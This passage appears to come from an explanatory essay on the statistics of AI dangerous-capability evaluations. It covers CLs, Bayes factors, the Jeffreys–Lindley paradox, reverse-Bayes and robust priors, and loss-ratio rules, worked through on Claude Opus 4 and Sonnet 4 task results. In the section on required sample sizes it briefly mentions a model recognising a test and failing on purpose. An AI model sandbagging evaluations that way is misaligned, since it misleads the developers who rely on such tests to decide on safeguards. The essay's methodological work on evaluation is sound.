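The step is valid because if the total is n or fewer, the background must be too. The numerator is the ordinary p-value for the signal hypothesis, and the denominator is the probability that background alone would give such a low count. The physicists exclude the signal only if the ratio is below 5%. In the example it is e^(−3.1) / e^(−3) = e^(−0.1), or about 90%, so they don't exclude the particle. The denominator can't be more than 1, so CLs is never smaller than the p-value and never makes exclusion easier.

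For a capability evaluation, the signal hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the threshold rate q₁, and the background hypothesis is that it succeeds at some lower rate q₀, typical of models that lack the capability. After k successes,

CLs = P(k or fewer successes at rate q₁) / P(k or fewer successes at rate q₀).

Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at a task in 10% of attempts and a harmless one in 8%. After 30 failures in a row, the p-value for "dangerous" is 0.9^30, or 4.2%, so a developer who relied only on a 5% cutoff would rule the capability out. CLs divides that p-value by the probability that a harmless model would also fail all 30 attempts, which is 0.92^30, or 8.2%. The result is 52%, far too high to rule the capability out, because the test distinguishes poorly between the two kinds of model.

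### When CLs and the likelihood ratio agree

With no successes, "k or fewer" means exactly zero, so there is only one outcome to count on each line of the fraction. CLs becomes

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n,

which is the likelihood ratio for the same two rates. It is also the quantity that Kaur uses to measure the evidence in a clean result. If harmless models never succeed at the task, then q₀ is 0 and all three measures are identical: the p-value, CLs and the likelihood ratio are each (1 − q₁)^n. A frequentist and a Bayesian who see a clean result on such a task have no reason to disagree about its strength, although they may still disagree about what to do.

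CLs and the likelihood ratio differ once the model succeeds at least once. Suppose Sonnet 4 had succeeded in 1 of its 29 attempts. The p-value against a 20% rate would be 1.3%, well below the cutoff. If harmless models succeed 10% of the time, CLs is 6.4% and the likelihood ratio is 7.4%, so a 5% rule based on CLs would not exclude the capability. If harmless models succeed only 5% of the time, the figures fall to 2.2% and 3.3%, and the rule would exclude it. With one success, the verdict therefore depends on harmless models' success rate, which Anthropic did not specify for this task and which an ordinary p-value does not require.

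That is a drawback of the method, because it gives evaluators something else to argue about. But they already disagreed, and using an ordinary p-value only hid the disagreement. Developers can also measure q₀ by running older models that everyone agrees are harmless.

Read explains that physicists wanted CLs to reproduce, for simple counts, the limit from a Bayesian calculation in which every signal strength starts out equally probable. The Particle Data Group confirms that the two limits coincide for the mean of a Poisson or normal distribution.

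Critics object that CLs is too conservative, since it wrongly excludes a true signal less often than the stated 5%. Read accepts this for statements about signal and background together, but he argues that physicists want to know about the signal alone. He says no exact method exists for that when there is background. Critics also object that no real series of experiments has the frequencies CLs describes, because nobody can switch off the background in some of the repetitions. Read accepts this too and treats CLs as an approximation. For a safety decision, being too conservative is the safer error, because it makes a model harder to clear.

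Read also explains what an exclusion means. Physicists at LEP, CERN's collider at the time, used CLs to exclude a Higgs boson lighter than 114.1 GeV (a unit of mass for particles) at the 95% level. For any mass in the excluded range, the method had less than a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a Higgs that was really there. This did not mean that the Higgs had a 95% chance of being heavier than 114.1 GeV. Likewise, a developer who excludes a 20% success rate at the 95% level has not shown that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

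### How many clean attempts it takes

The formula for a clean result also gives the number of attempts required. To rule out a success rate q after seeing no successes, the evaluator needs enough attempts, n, that (1 − q)^n falls below the cutoff. The table assumes that harmless models never succeed.

| Success rate to exclude | At 5% | At three sigma | At five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 | 68 |
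| 1% | 299 | 658 | 1,499 |

If the rate is low, dividing 3 by it gives roughly the number of trials, all without an event, needed to reject that rate in a 5% test. Five sigma requires 15 instead of 3. The Particle Data Group's table of limits gives 3 as the largest average number of events still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing none.

Five sigma therefore takes about five times as many attempts as the 5% level. For a quick automated task with a 20% threshold rate, 68 attempts is feasible, and a developer who wants a demanding standard for ruling out a capability could adopt five sigma. It probably isn't feasible for a two-day exercise with human participants, or for a threshold rate of 1%. The extra attempts protect only against bad luck, so they don't help if a model recognises the test and fails on purpose.

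The CLs test needs more clean prompts if acceptable models also sometimes produce harmful output. Kaur gives the same figure of 299 clean prompts for keeping the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. Suppose an acceptable model produces harmful output in 0.5% of attempts. After 299 clean prompts, CLs is then 22%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 4.5 to 1. It takes 595 clean prompts to bring CLs below 5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the ordinary test but slightly too small for the CLs version.

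Requiring zero successes to clear a model can waste information. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, for the same error rate, a rule that allows a limited number of successes in the full sample is at least as good at clearing harmless models as a rule that allows none in part of it. On the deduplication task, one rule clears a model if its first 14 attempts all fail. Another uses all 46 attempts, 32 more than the first, and clears the model if it succeeds at most 4 times. The second rule is slightly less likely to clear a model at the 20% threshold rate (3.3% against 4.4%), but it clears a model with a true rate of 5% in 92% of evaluations, compared with 49% for the first.

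### Showing that a capability is absent

One good demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that its success rate is low enough to satisfy a policy requires a statistical inference about attempts that nobody ran. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat this as a test whose null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is at or above a safety threshold. They derive exact tests for small samples, with power curves for each, and versions for stopping early and for checking several capabilities at once.

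They then applied these tools to published evaluations. Several widely cited reports that a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' own policy claims. This matters because the EU's AI Act and leading developers' voluntary commitments increasingly call for testing before release, and a negative finding lets the release go ahead.

The deduplication task shows the effect of low power. Suppose a model's true rate is 10%, half the threshold rate, so the correct verdict is to clear it. An exact test at the 5% level would clear it only 20% of the time with 29 attempts, 51% with 46, and 81% with 90. An evaluator who runs 29 attempts and fails to reject "crossed" has therefore learned little, because that result is likely even for a model well below the threshold.

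For rare events the power can be exactly zero. If the success rate of concern is 1%, an evaluation with 46 attempts can't exclude it at the 5% level even if every attempt fails, because that result would happen 63% of the time at a 1% rate. The evaluator can still report which rates the result does exclude. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) pairs the p-value for a result with no successes, (1 − q)^n for success rate q and n attempts, with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the rate at which that p-value equals the cutoff. For 46 failed attempts the limit is 6.3%. Reporting it shows readers that the evaluation excluded a 20% success rate but not a 1% rate.

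## Compute a Bayes factor and see what it depends on

A Bayes factor for the deduplication task depends on which success rates the hypotheses "crossed" and "not crossed" allow, and on how probable each rate is under each hypothesis. These choices matter a lot when the count is small. For Claude Sonnet 4's 8 successes in 29 attempts, the Bayes factor can be above or below 1 under defensible choices, so the choice can change which hypothesis the data favour.

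### From single rates to ranges of rates

Suppose "crossed" means a true rate of exactly 30% and "not crossed" means exactly 20%. A success is 30/20 = 1.5 times as probable under "crossed", and a failure is 70/80 = 0.875 times as probable. Each attempt multiplies the likelihood ratio by one of these two numbers. (The number of ways to order the successes is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels.) For Claude Opus 4's 15 successes and 31 failures, the result is

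1.5^15 × 0.875^31 = 438 × 0.0159 = 7.0.

If "crossed" means a 30% success rate and "not crossed" means 20%, the evidence from successes and failures cancels out at an observed rate of 24.8%, and any higher rate favours "crossed". If "crossed" means 40%, the break-even rate rises to 29.3%. Sonnet 4's observed rate of 27.6% lies between the two, so its 8 successes favour 30% over 20%, but 20% over 40%.

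When a hypothesis allows a continuous range of rates, the averaging becomes an integral. Write L(θ) for the probability of the observed count if the true rate is θ, and g(θ) for the within-hypothesis prior, a curve with a total area of 1. The probability of the count under the hypothesis is then

∫ L(θ) g(θ) dθ,

and the Bayes factor is this integral for "crossed" divided by the same integral for "not crossed".

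The arithmetic is easiest if g is flat. Suppose "not crossed" spreads its probability evenly over rates from 0% to 20%, and "crossed" does the same from 20% to 100%. For 15 successes in 46 attempts, 1.7% of the area under L(θ) lies below 20% and 98.3% lies above. (A spreadsheet can calculate these shares from the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, for k successes in n attempts.) Dividing each share by the width of its range gives the average height of the curve there, so

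Bayes factor = (0.983 / 0.8) ÷ (0.0171 / 0.2) = 14.

Here are the results of this calculation and four others. Numbers above 1 favour "crossed".

| "Not crossed" means | "Crossed" means | Opus 4, 15 of 46 | Sonnet 4, 8 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate below 20% | Any rate above 20% | 14 | 1.7 |
| Exactly 20% | Any rate above 20% | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Exactly 20% | Exactly 30% | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Exactly 20% | Exactly 40% | 4.4 | 0.61 |
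| Exactly 10% | Exactly 30% | 5,900 | 33 |

An evaluator who started with even odds that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would end at a 93% probability under the hypotheses in the top row, and at 61% under those in the row below. Different starting odds would change both figures, but which odds to start from is a separate dispute.

Sonnet 4's Bayes factor of 0.36 favours "exactly 20%" by nearly 3 to 1, even though its observed rate was above 20%. For "any rate above 20%", the calculation averages the probability of the result over all those rates, including rates such as 60% and 90%, at which 8 successes in 29 attempts would be extremely unlikely. These high rates pull the average below the probability of the same result at exactly 20%, a rate that fits the data fairly well.

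Comparing 30% with 10% gives much larger Bayes factors because the two rates are further apart and the threshold lies between them. This comparison makes sense if harmless models cluster around 10% and dangerous ones around 30%, but it would be misleading for a model whose rate might well be 19%.

### How much the within-hypothesis prior matters

The top row of the table tests whether the success rate was above or below 20%, as Anthropic's threshold did, but using flat curves is still a choice. Suppose an evaluator thinks no current model could succeed more than half the time, and limits "crossed" to rates from 20% to 50%. The Bayes factor for Opus 4 then rises from 14 to 38, because "crossed" no longer assigns probability to rates that the data rule out. If the evaluator instead keeps the wide range for "crossed" and limits "not crossed" to rates from 10% to 20%, the factor falls to 7. For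 Sonnet 4, the first change gives a factor of 4.5 and the second gives 0.86.

Narrowing "crossed" to a top rate of 50% multiplies the Bayes factor by about 0.8/0.3, or 2.7, whether there are 46 attempts or 460, as long as rates above 50% fit the data badly. But if Opus 4 had succeeded on 32.6% of 460 attempts, the evidence for "crossed" would have been so strong that a factor of 2.7 would hardly matter. With only a few dozen attempts and a success rate near the threshold, that factor can change the conclusion.

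Evaluators can reduce disagreement about the curves by basing them on data, such as the success rates of earlier models whose status nobody disputes. They should also fix the curves before they see the count, for the same reason they should choose a null hypothesis in advance.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

For a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor increasingly favours an exact null hypothesis, such as "exactly 20%", as the sample grows. With a large enough sample, a test can reject the null at five sigma while the Bayes factor strongly supports it. Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayesian hypothesis testing in the 1930s, noticed the effect, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957.

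Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives a formula for measurements that follow a normal curve. Let σ be the spread of a single measurement, n the number of measurements, z the distance of the result from the null in sigma, and τ the width of the range over which the alternative spreads its probability. When τ is much larger than σ/√n, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is roughly

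√n × (τ/σ) × e^(−z²/2).

The last term compares the null with the single value that best fits the data, and it depends only on the sigma level. The rest is a penalty on the alternative for spreading its probability over many values. A sample of n measurements narrows the true value to a region about σ/√n wide, and the alternative put only a small share of its probability there. The region and that share both shrink as n grows, so at a fixed sigma level, four times as many measurements double the support for the null. Cousins calls the inverse of this penalty the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

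In the table, the number of deduplication attempts grows while the p-value stays near 3%. The last two columns give the Bayes factor in favour of a rate above 20%, using a flat prior over each range.

| Attempts | Successes | Observed rate | p-value | Against "exactly 20%" | Against "below 20%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 15 | 32.6% | 3.0% | 1.6 | 14 |
| 460 | 109 | 23.7% | 2.9% | 0.40 | 10 |
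| 4,600 | 972 | 21.1% | 2.9% | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| 46,000 | 9,362 | 20.4% | 3.0% | 0.034 | 8.2 |

By the bottom row, the data favour "exactly 20%" over "any rate above 20%" by about 30 to 1, even though the p-value is low enough to reject 20% at the 5% level. The p-value is low because an observed rate of 20.4% is a little further from 20% than chance usually produces. The Bayes factor favours 20% because the observed rate is still far closer to 20% than anyone would expect from a model whose true rate could be anywhere up to 100%.

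### Why the paradox matters less here

The penalty for a vague alternative grows with sample size. With 46 attempts, the data are 7.5 times as likely under the best-fitting success rate as under a rate of exactly 20%. Spreading the alternative over 80 percentage points divides that ratio by 4.8, leaving a Bayes factor of 1.6. With 46,000 attempts, the ratio is 5.9 and the penalty is 175, leaving a Bayes factor of about 0.03.

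*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats the paradox partly as a warning to Bayesians about improper priors, which spread their weight over an infinite range. If τ can grow without limit, so can the support for the null, whatever the data. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, so a flat prior above the threshold can be at most 80 percentage points wide.

The more important reason is that a threshold question rarely involves an exact null. Nobody believes that Opus 4's true success rate might be exactly 20%. Anthropic chose 20% as the threshold, and the real alternatives are rates above and below it. In the last column of the table, both hypotheses cover a range, so a more precise measurement penalises them about equally, and the Bayes factor falls slowly and levels off near 8.

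*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the exact null with an interval avoids the paradox, but according to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), a narrow interval can still distort the result as the sample grows. Cousins finds that the paradox arises when the null is much narrower than the measurement error, and the measurement error is much narrower than the alternative. With 46 attempts and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, so a null of "between 19% and 21%" would behave like an exact one, while "anything below 20%" would not.

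Some evaluations do come close to having an exact null. In a trial with human participants, for example, it is plausible that access to a model makes no difference at all to their performance, and an evaluator might reasonably give that hypothesis its own probability.

### Whether p-values overstate the evidence

The paradox is the extreme case of a more general complaint, that a p-value makes the evidence against the null look stronger than it is. Two papers in the same 1987 issue of a statistics journal reached opposite conclusions about this complaint. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, considered an exact null and a normally distributed measurement, starting from even odds. They calculated the lowest probability the null could have after the data if the analyst chose the within-hypothesis prior that most favored the alternative, then repeated the calculation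 for progressively more reasonable families of prior.

| Priors allowed for the alternative | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
| Symmetric around the null | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Symmetric, and never rising away from the null | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| A normal curve centred on the null | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

At a p-value of 5%, the null therefore has a probability of at least 29% unless the prior favours particular alternatives. These lower limits don't depend on sample size. With a fixed prior similar to the one Jeffreys recommended, the probability of the null at p = 5% is 37% for 10 measurements, 52% for 50 and 82% for 1,000. The gap between the p-value and the probability of the null is already large in samples the size of a typical capability evaluation, though the paradox contributes little to it at that size.

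Berger and Sellke traced most of the gap to the definition of the p-value, which replaces the observed result with "this result or a more extreme one". If an evaluator learned only that Opus 4 had succeeded in at least 15 of 46 deduplication attempts, the Bayes factor for "any rate above 20%" against "exactly 20%" would be 28. Most rates above 20% would usually produce at least 15 successes, whereas a rate of 20% would do so only 3% of the time. Once the evaluator learns that the count was exactly 15, the factor drops to 1.6, because most of those higher rates would usually produce more than 15 successes.

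Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, studied a null that covers everything on one side of a line, as "not crossed" does. (This is Roger Berger; James Berger wrote the other paper with Thomas Sellke.) They also started from even odds and looked for the lowest probability the null could have. For measurements with a symmetric distribution like the normal curve, and for several broad families of symmetric prior, that probability was exactly the p-value. For some other distributions and priors, it was lower. A p-value can therefore match a legitimate Bayesian answer and does not always overstate the evidence.

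A similar relation holds for binomial counts, although their results don't cover success rates directly. If the prior weight on each rate θ is proportional to 1/θ, the posterior probability that the rate is below 20% equals the p-value exactly. A single flat prior from 0% to 100% gives nearly the same value, as the table shows. That prior assigns an 80% probability to "crossed" before any data, so the last column repeats the calculation from even odds.

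| Model | p-value | Probability of "not crossed", flat prior from 0% to 100% | Same, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 12.9% | 37% |

For both models, the p-value lies between the two Bayesian answers. They disagree much less than they would with an exact null, which would still have a 39% probability after Opus 4's result if it started at even odds.

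Casella and Berger also argued that giving an exact null half of the prior probability is not impartial. When the data fall above the threshold, the null fits them best if all its prior weight is exactly at the threshold. For Opus 4, moving the weight of "not crossed" from the whole range below 20% to exactly 20% cuts the Bayes factor from 14 to 1.6. No other distribution of that weight at or below 20% would make it smaller.

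Replying to commentators on the two papers, including Casella and Berger, Berger and Sellke argued that exact nulls are often realistic. One commentator, Morris, had used an example about voters' preferences, where nobody has a reason to expect an exact tie. Berger and Sellke applied the same numbers to a comparison of two new medical treatments, with a 50% prior probability that neither worked. With 2,000 observations, the probability of the null was 39%, compared with 2.4% in Morris's version. The p-value was the same in both, so no single rule could convert it into the probability of the null.

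Whether the two methods disagree therefore depends mostly on the choice of null, and capability thresholds are much more like the voting example than the medical one. James Berger later wrote that the methods disagree mainly when testing precise hypotheses and often give similar numbers for one-sided tests. A developer testing whether a success rate is above 20% has less reason to distrust a p-value than the famous examples suggest.

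### A limit that needs only the p-value

Readers of a published evaluation may have a p-value but not the data. Under certain conditions, a simple formula gives the strongest Bayes factor that the p-value could represent. If the null is exact, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common. Suppose the density of p under the alternative is α × p^(α − 1), with α between 0 and 1. This is a beta distribution, and its density rises more steeply as p approaches 0 when α is smaller.

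The density under the null is 1, so the Bayes factor against the null is α × p^(α − 1). Nobody knows α, but calculus gives the value that makes this largest, which is α = −1/ln p. Substituting it gives

largest Bayes factor against the null = 1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The bound applies only when p is below 1/e, or about 37%, because otherwise the best α would not be less than 1.

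Under this bound, a p-value of 5% corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5, and a p-value of 1% to at most 8. For one-sided results, the maximum is 41 at three sigma and about 85,000 at five sigma. The 5% bound agrees with Berger and Sellke's minimum probability of 29% for the null.

The bound depends on the assumed shape of the density. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares this bound with one by Held and Ott, who used a different beta distribution and got a maximum of 7.55 for a p-value of 5%. The paper's own method, which estimates the Bayes factor instead of bounding it, gives 2.05.

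*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends the −e p ln p bound because it needs only the p-value. The paper reports that the bound is accurate for many common two-sided tests. If the null is exact and the alternative is one-sided, results can exceed the bound, but usually not by much.

For a capability threshold, the bound can be far too low. Opus 4's p-value of 3.0% gives a maximum Bayes factor of 3.5, but four of the five Bayes factors calculated for it at the start of this section are higher. The exception, 1.6, comes from comparing "exactly 20%" with a broad spread of higher rates, which is close to what the bound assumes. Choosing a single rate near the observed one gives 7.0, and letting the null cover everything below 20% gives 14. A reader who applied the bound could therefore underestimate the evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which would favour weaker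 safeguards.

### A Higgs search worked both ways

In *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches*, Fowlie (2019) measured the gap between the two methods in particle physics, where p-values are the norm. He built a simplified model of the search by the ATLAS experiment at CERN for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. He then simulated 100,000 experiments without a Higgs boson and 100,000 with one, at each of six sample sizes. For each experiment, he calculated a p-value that allowed for the range of masses searched, and the probability that there was no new particle, starting from even odds. He converted that probability to a sigma level so that the two results could be compared.

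The Bayesian sigma levels were typically one to two sigma lower. A five-sigma result became about four sigma, a three-sigma result became about one, and a two-sigma result disappeared. When p-values were below 0.1%, the probability that there was no particle was usually 100 to 1,000 times the p-value.

Fowlie then tried 13 other priors for the particle's mass and the strength of its signal. With seven vague priors (including the original), results between one and four sigma always lost roughly one sigma or more. More specific priors made the outcome less predictable. If physicists had known both the mass and the signal strength in advance, the gap would have been small for strong results. If they had confidently expected a mass of 140 GeV instead of the true 125 GeV, a five-sigma result would have dropped to about three.

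The explanation agrees with Berger and Sellke's. When Fowlie's Bayesian calculation used only the fact that the result was at least as extreme as the one observed, the two methods gave similar numbers. He also found that the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox appeared with only some priors. It was nearly absent when he spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude of signal strength, because such a prior doesn't favour any particular scale.

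When the simulated Higgs boson was real but the experiment had collected little data, the median probability of "no particle" rose from 50% to about 60%. The signal was too weak to stand out, and the Bayes factor penalised the alternative for allowing much stronger signals. Sonnet 4's factor of 0.36 against "exactly 20%" has the same cause. A Bayes factor that mildly favours "not crossed" may therefore show only that the alternative was vague and the sample was small.

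When Fowlie set the two methods' cutoffs to give the same rate of false alarms, they detected real signals of the particle almost equally often. The methods differed in how strong a given result appeared to be, and a cutoff can correct for that.

His model left out systematic errors, and he warns against assuming the same gap even in other physics searches. We can infer even less from the gap about capability thresholds, because "no new particle" is an exact null hypothesis.

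Fowlie had earlier compared the methods on real data from a false alarm. In 2015 ATLAS and another experiment, CMS, saw hints of a particle at 750 GeV. The p-value in the ATLAS data was about 2%, while he calculated about a 20% probability that there was no particle. The hints disappeared when the experiments collected more data.

### Why physicists keep p-values, and how Bayesians reply

Cousins, a particle physicist who has studied these criticisms for decades, defends p-values even though the paradox applies to his field. Some statisticians dismiss the paradox because they think no null hypothesis is ever exactly true. He replies that physicists often believe their null hypothesis, the Standard Model of particle physics, holds to much greater precision than they can measure.

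Cousins's main objection to Bayes factors is that physicists have no good way to choose τ, the width of the alternative. His talk *Testing a sharp null hypothesis versus a continuous alternative* (Cousins, 2021) describes a search he helped to lead in the 1980s for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. Earlier work had ruled out rates above about 1 in 10^8, the new experiment could measure down to about 1 in 10^11, and guesses about the true rate varied wildly. Under the paradox formula, a three-sigma signal would favour "no decay" by about 11 to 1 if τ were 10^−8, but would favour a new decay by 9 to 1 if τ were 10^−10.

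The growth with sample size also troubles him. Some searches have become nearly 10,000 times more precise since the 1980s, and he doesn't think physicists should discount a given sigma level by a similar factor. A tiny effect can be as important as a large one. For example, any confirmed proton decay, however rare, would reveal new physics. Alongside p-values, physicists nearly always report confidence intervals, which show how large the effect is and how precisely the experiment measured it.

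Bayesians disagree about how to reply. Some would shrink τ in proportion to 1/√n, which cancels the √n in the formula. Maurice Bartlett suggested this in 1957, and David Cox later defended it, arguing that people seldom test a null unless the plausible alternatives are close to it. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches a similar result by constructing priors that remove the Bayes factor's dependence on n, and with it the paradox.

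Jeffreys and others set τ to the spread of a single measurement because the problem has no other scale. Cousins objects that a particle detector combines many kinds of data, so what counts as a single measurement is often unclear. José Bernardo, another Bayesian, rejects putting a lump of probability on an exact null and tests hypotheses differently.

Cousins's objections carry less weight for a task like deduplication, because the number of attempts is known, the success rate has fixed limits, and the null covers a range. The choice of curves on either side of the threshold is still a problem, but Berger and Sellke offer a practical way to handle it, which is to publish the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors and let readers choose their own. For Opus 4, every comparison above that puts the boundary at 20% favours "crossed", by factors of 1.6 to 38. For Sonnet 4, the range is 0.36 to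 4.5, and publishing it would show readers that 29 attempts were too few to establish which way the evidence points.

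## Set the bar for action when the prior is disputed

A Bayes factor of 14 is not enough to decide whether a developer should restrict Claude Opus 4. Two people can accept the same 15 successes in 46 attempts and still disagree about what to do. They may disagree about the prior odds, which reflect how likely it seemed, before any testing, that the model had crossed the threshold. Or they may disagree about the within-hypothesis prior, which describes how often a model that had crossed the threshold would succeed at the task.

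The Bayes factor leaves out the prior odds but depends on the within-hypothesis prior. For Opus 4, changing that prior moved the Bayes factor from 1.6 to 38. This dependence goes away only if each hypothesis specifies a single success rate. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) shows that a larger likelihood ratio between two such hypotheses means stronger support under every possible prior. Few evaluators could specify a single rate for "crossed", so they have to settle the disputes over both the prior odds and the within-hypothesis prior, or show that the decision doesn't depend on them.

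### Weigh the two mistakes

If the developer leaves the model unrestricted, the expected cost is the probability that it has crossed times the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe. If the developer restricts it, the expected cost is the probability that it has not crossed times the cost of restricting a safe model. Restricting is the better choice when the first product is larger. Dividing one by the other gives the posterior odds times the loss ratio, which is the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe divided by the cost of restricting a safe one. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the developer should restrict the model if

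prior odds × Bayes factor × loss ratio > 1.

Kaur derives the same rule for test results with no harmful outputs. With a loss ratio of 100, the rule means restricting any model with more than about a 1% probability of having crossed the threshold.

Suppose a sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 99 that Opus 4 has crossed the threshold, and another reader starts at even odds. After a Bayes factor of 14, the sceptic ends at a probability of about 13% and the other reader at 93%. Multiplying each reader's posterior odds by a loss ratio of 100 gives about 14 for the sceptic and 1,400 for the other reader. Both results are above 1, so both readers restrict the model.

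The evaluation contributed less to this agreement than it seems. Before any testing, the sceptic's product was 100/99, just above 1, so even the sceptic would have restricted an untested model. When a missed danger is that harmful, evaluations are mainly useful for clearing models, and people with different priors need different amounts of evidence to clear one.

If Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded in 5 of its 29 attempts instead of 8, the Bayes factor, with flat curves on each side of the 20% threshold rate, would be 0.19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of "not crossed". The sceptic's product would fall to 0.19, so the sceptic would leave the model unrestricted. The other reader's product would be 19, so that reader would restrict it, despite thinking there is only a 16% chance that it has crossed. With 29 attempts and a loss ratio of 100, the sceptic leaves a model unrestricted if it has up to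 7 successes and the other reader does so if it has at most 1, so they disagree about every count from 2 to 7.

If the loss ratio is below about 7, the two readers would also disagree about Opus 4, with the sceptic leaving it unrestricted and the other reader still restricting it.

Under the rule, a tenfold change in the loss ratio has exactly the same effect as a tenfold change in the prior odds, so two people can reach the same verdict when one thinks a crossing is likely and the other thinks it is unlikely but disastrous. In Kaur's template for reporting evaluations, evaluators report both numbers so that readers can see where they disagree. The rule also simplifies the losses by treating every model above the threshold as equally dangerous, whether its success rate is 21% or 90%.

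### Find the prior that would change the verdict

If nobody can agree on the prior odds, an evaluator can calculate which prior odds would change the decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed working backwards in this way in 1950. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells his example about extrasensory perception. A person guesses random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right. Each correct guess is ten times as probable if the person has the power (and so never misses) as if they are guessing by chance, so n correct guesses give a likelihood ratio of 10^n.

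Believers and sceptics will never agree on the prior odds of extrasensory perception. After three correct guesses, a sceptic can still reject it if their prior odds were below 1 in 1,000. But to reject it after 20, they have to defend prior odds below 1 in 10^20.

The decision whether to restrict a model switches at the point where the prior odds that it has crossed the threshold equal 1 / (Bayes factor × loss ratio). The table converts those odds to probabilities, using Bayes factors of 14 for Opus 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4. Someone whose prior probability is below the table's value would leave the model unrestricted.

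| Loss ratio | Opus 4, 15 of 46 | Sonnet 4, 8 of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.06% |

At a loss ratio of 100, anyone who opposes restricting Opus 4 has to argue that its prior probability of having crossed the threshold was below about 1 in 1,400, which would be hard to defend for a new frontier model. For Sonnet 4 the figure is about 1 in 170, which a determined sceptic might defend.

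Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' theorem allows cheating, because people can pick whichever prior gives the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues reply that the method doesn't make this inevitable. The calculation only finds the prior that a conclusion requires, and people can then check whether that prior is plausible given what was already known. A developer that published the table above would not be choosing a prior.

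### Report the range over a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis repeats the calculation for many priors and reports the lowest and highest answers. James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. One way to define the set of priors comes from Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. They start with a best-guess prior and replace a share of it, ε, with some other distribution:

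prior = (1 − ε) × best guess + ε × alternative.

Suppose the best guess for Opus 4 is a flat curve on each side of 20%, and a critic may move a tenth of each curve's probability to any other rates on the same side. The Bayes factor can then range from 7 to 22. It is lowest when the critic moves a tenth of "crossed" to a rate of 100%, where 15 successes in 46 attempts would be impossible, and a tenth of "not crossed" to 20%, the rate on that side that fits the result best. It is highest when the critic moves the "crossed" tenth to 32.6%, the observed rate, and the "not crossed" tenth to 0%, where the result would be impossible.

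If the prior odds can also range from 1:99 to 1:1, the probability that Opus 4 has crossed the threshold ranges from 7% to 96%. With a loss ratio of 100, the decision is to restrict the model throughout that range. The decision to restrict Sonnet 4 is much less secure, because its lowest product is only 1.1 and falls to 0.8 if the critic may move a fifth of each curve instead of a tenth.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, use a related method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who states probabilities only for ranges of failure rates, and only where there is strong evidence. Many priors fit these statements, and they derive the one that gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation, given the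 software's test record. This prior puts all the probability for each range on a single failure rate. Nobody would believe that literally, but it gives the worst case consistent with what the assessor stated.

Salako and Muhammad distinguish this conservative approach from robust analysis. A robust analysis reports the gap between the bounds, and a small gap means that ignorance about the prior has little effect on the result. A conservative analysis checks only whether the worst value is still acceptable. The conservative version is more useful for clearing a model, because the width of the range doesn't matter if even the highest probability of a crossing is low enough. Both versions still rely on the statistical model. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence between test runs could change the conservative answer significantly.

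The set of priors can also be too broad to be useful. If the critic could move all of each curve instead of a tenth of it, the Bayes factor for Opus 4 could be anything from zero to infinity. Putting the whole "crossed" curve at 100% makes the result impossible if the model has crossed the threshold, and putting the whole "not crossed" curve at 0% makes it impossible if the model hasn't.

Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, attribute this kind of failure to the order of the calculation. The analyst finds the bounds after seeing the data, and some priors in the set may have given those data almost no probability, so the bounds can be wider after the data than before. An evaluator must therefore justify the set of priors, just as they would a single prior, and should exclude those that nobody would have defended before the test.

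### The priors inside a significance bar

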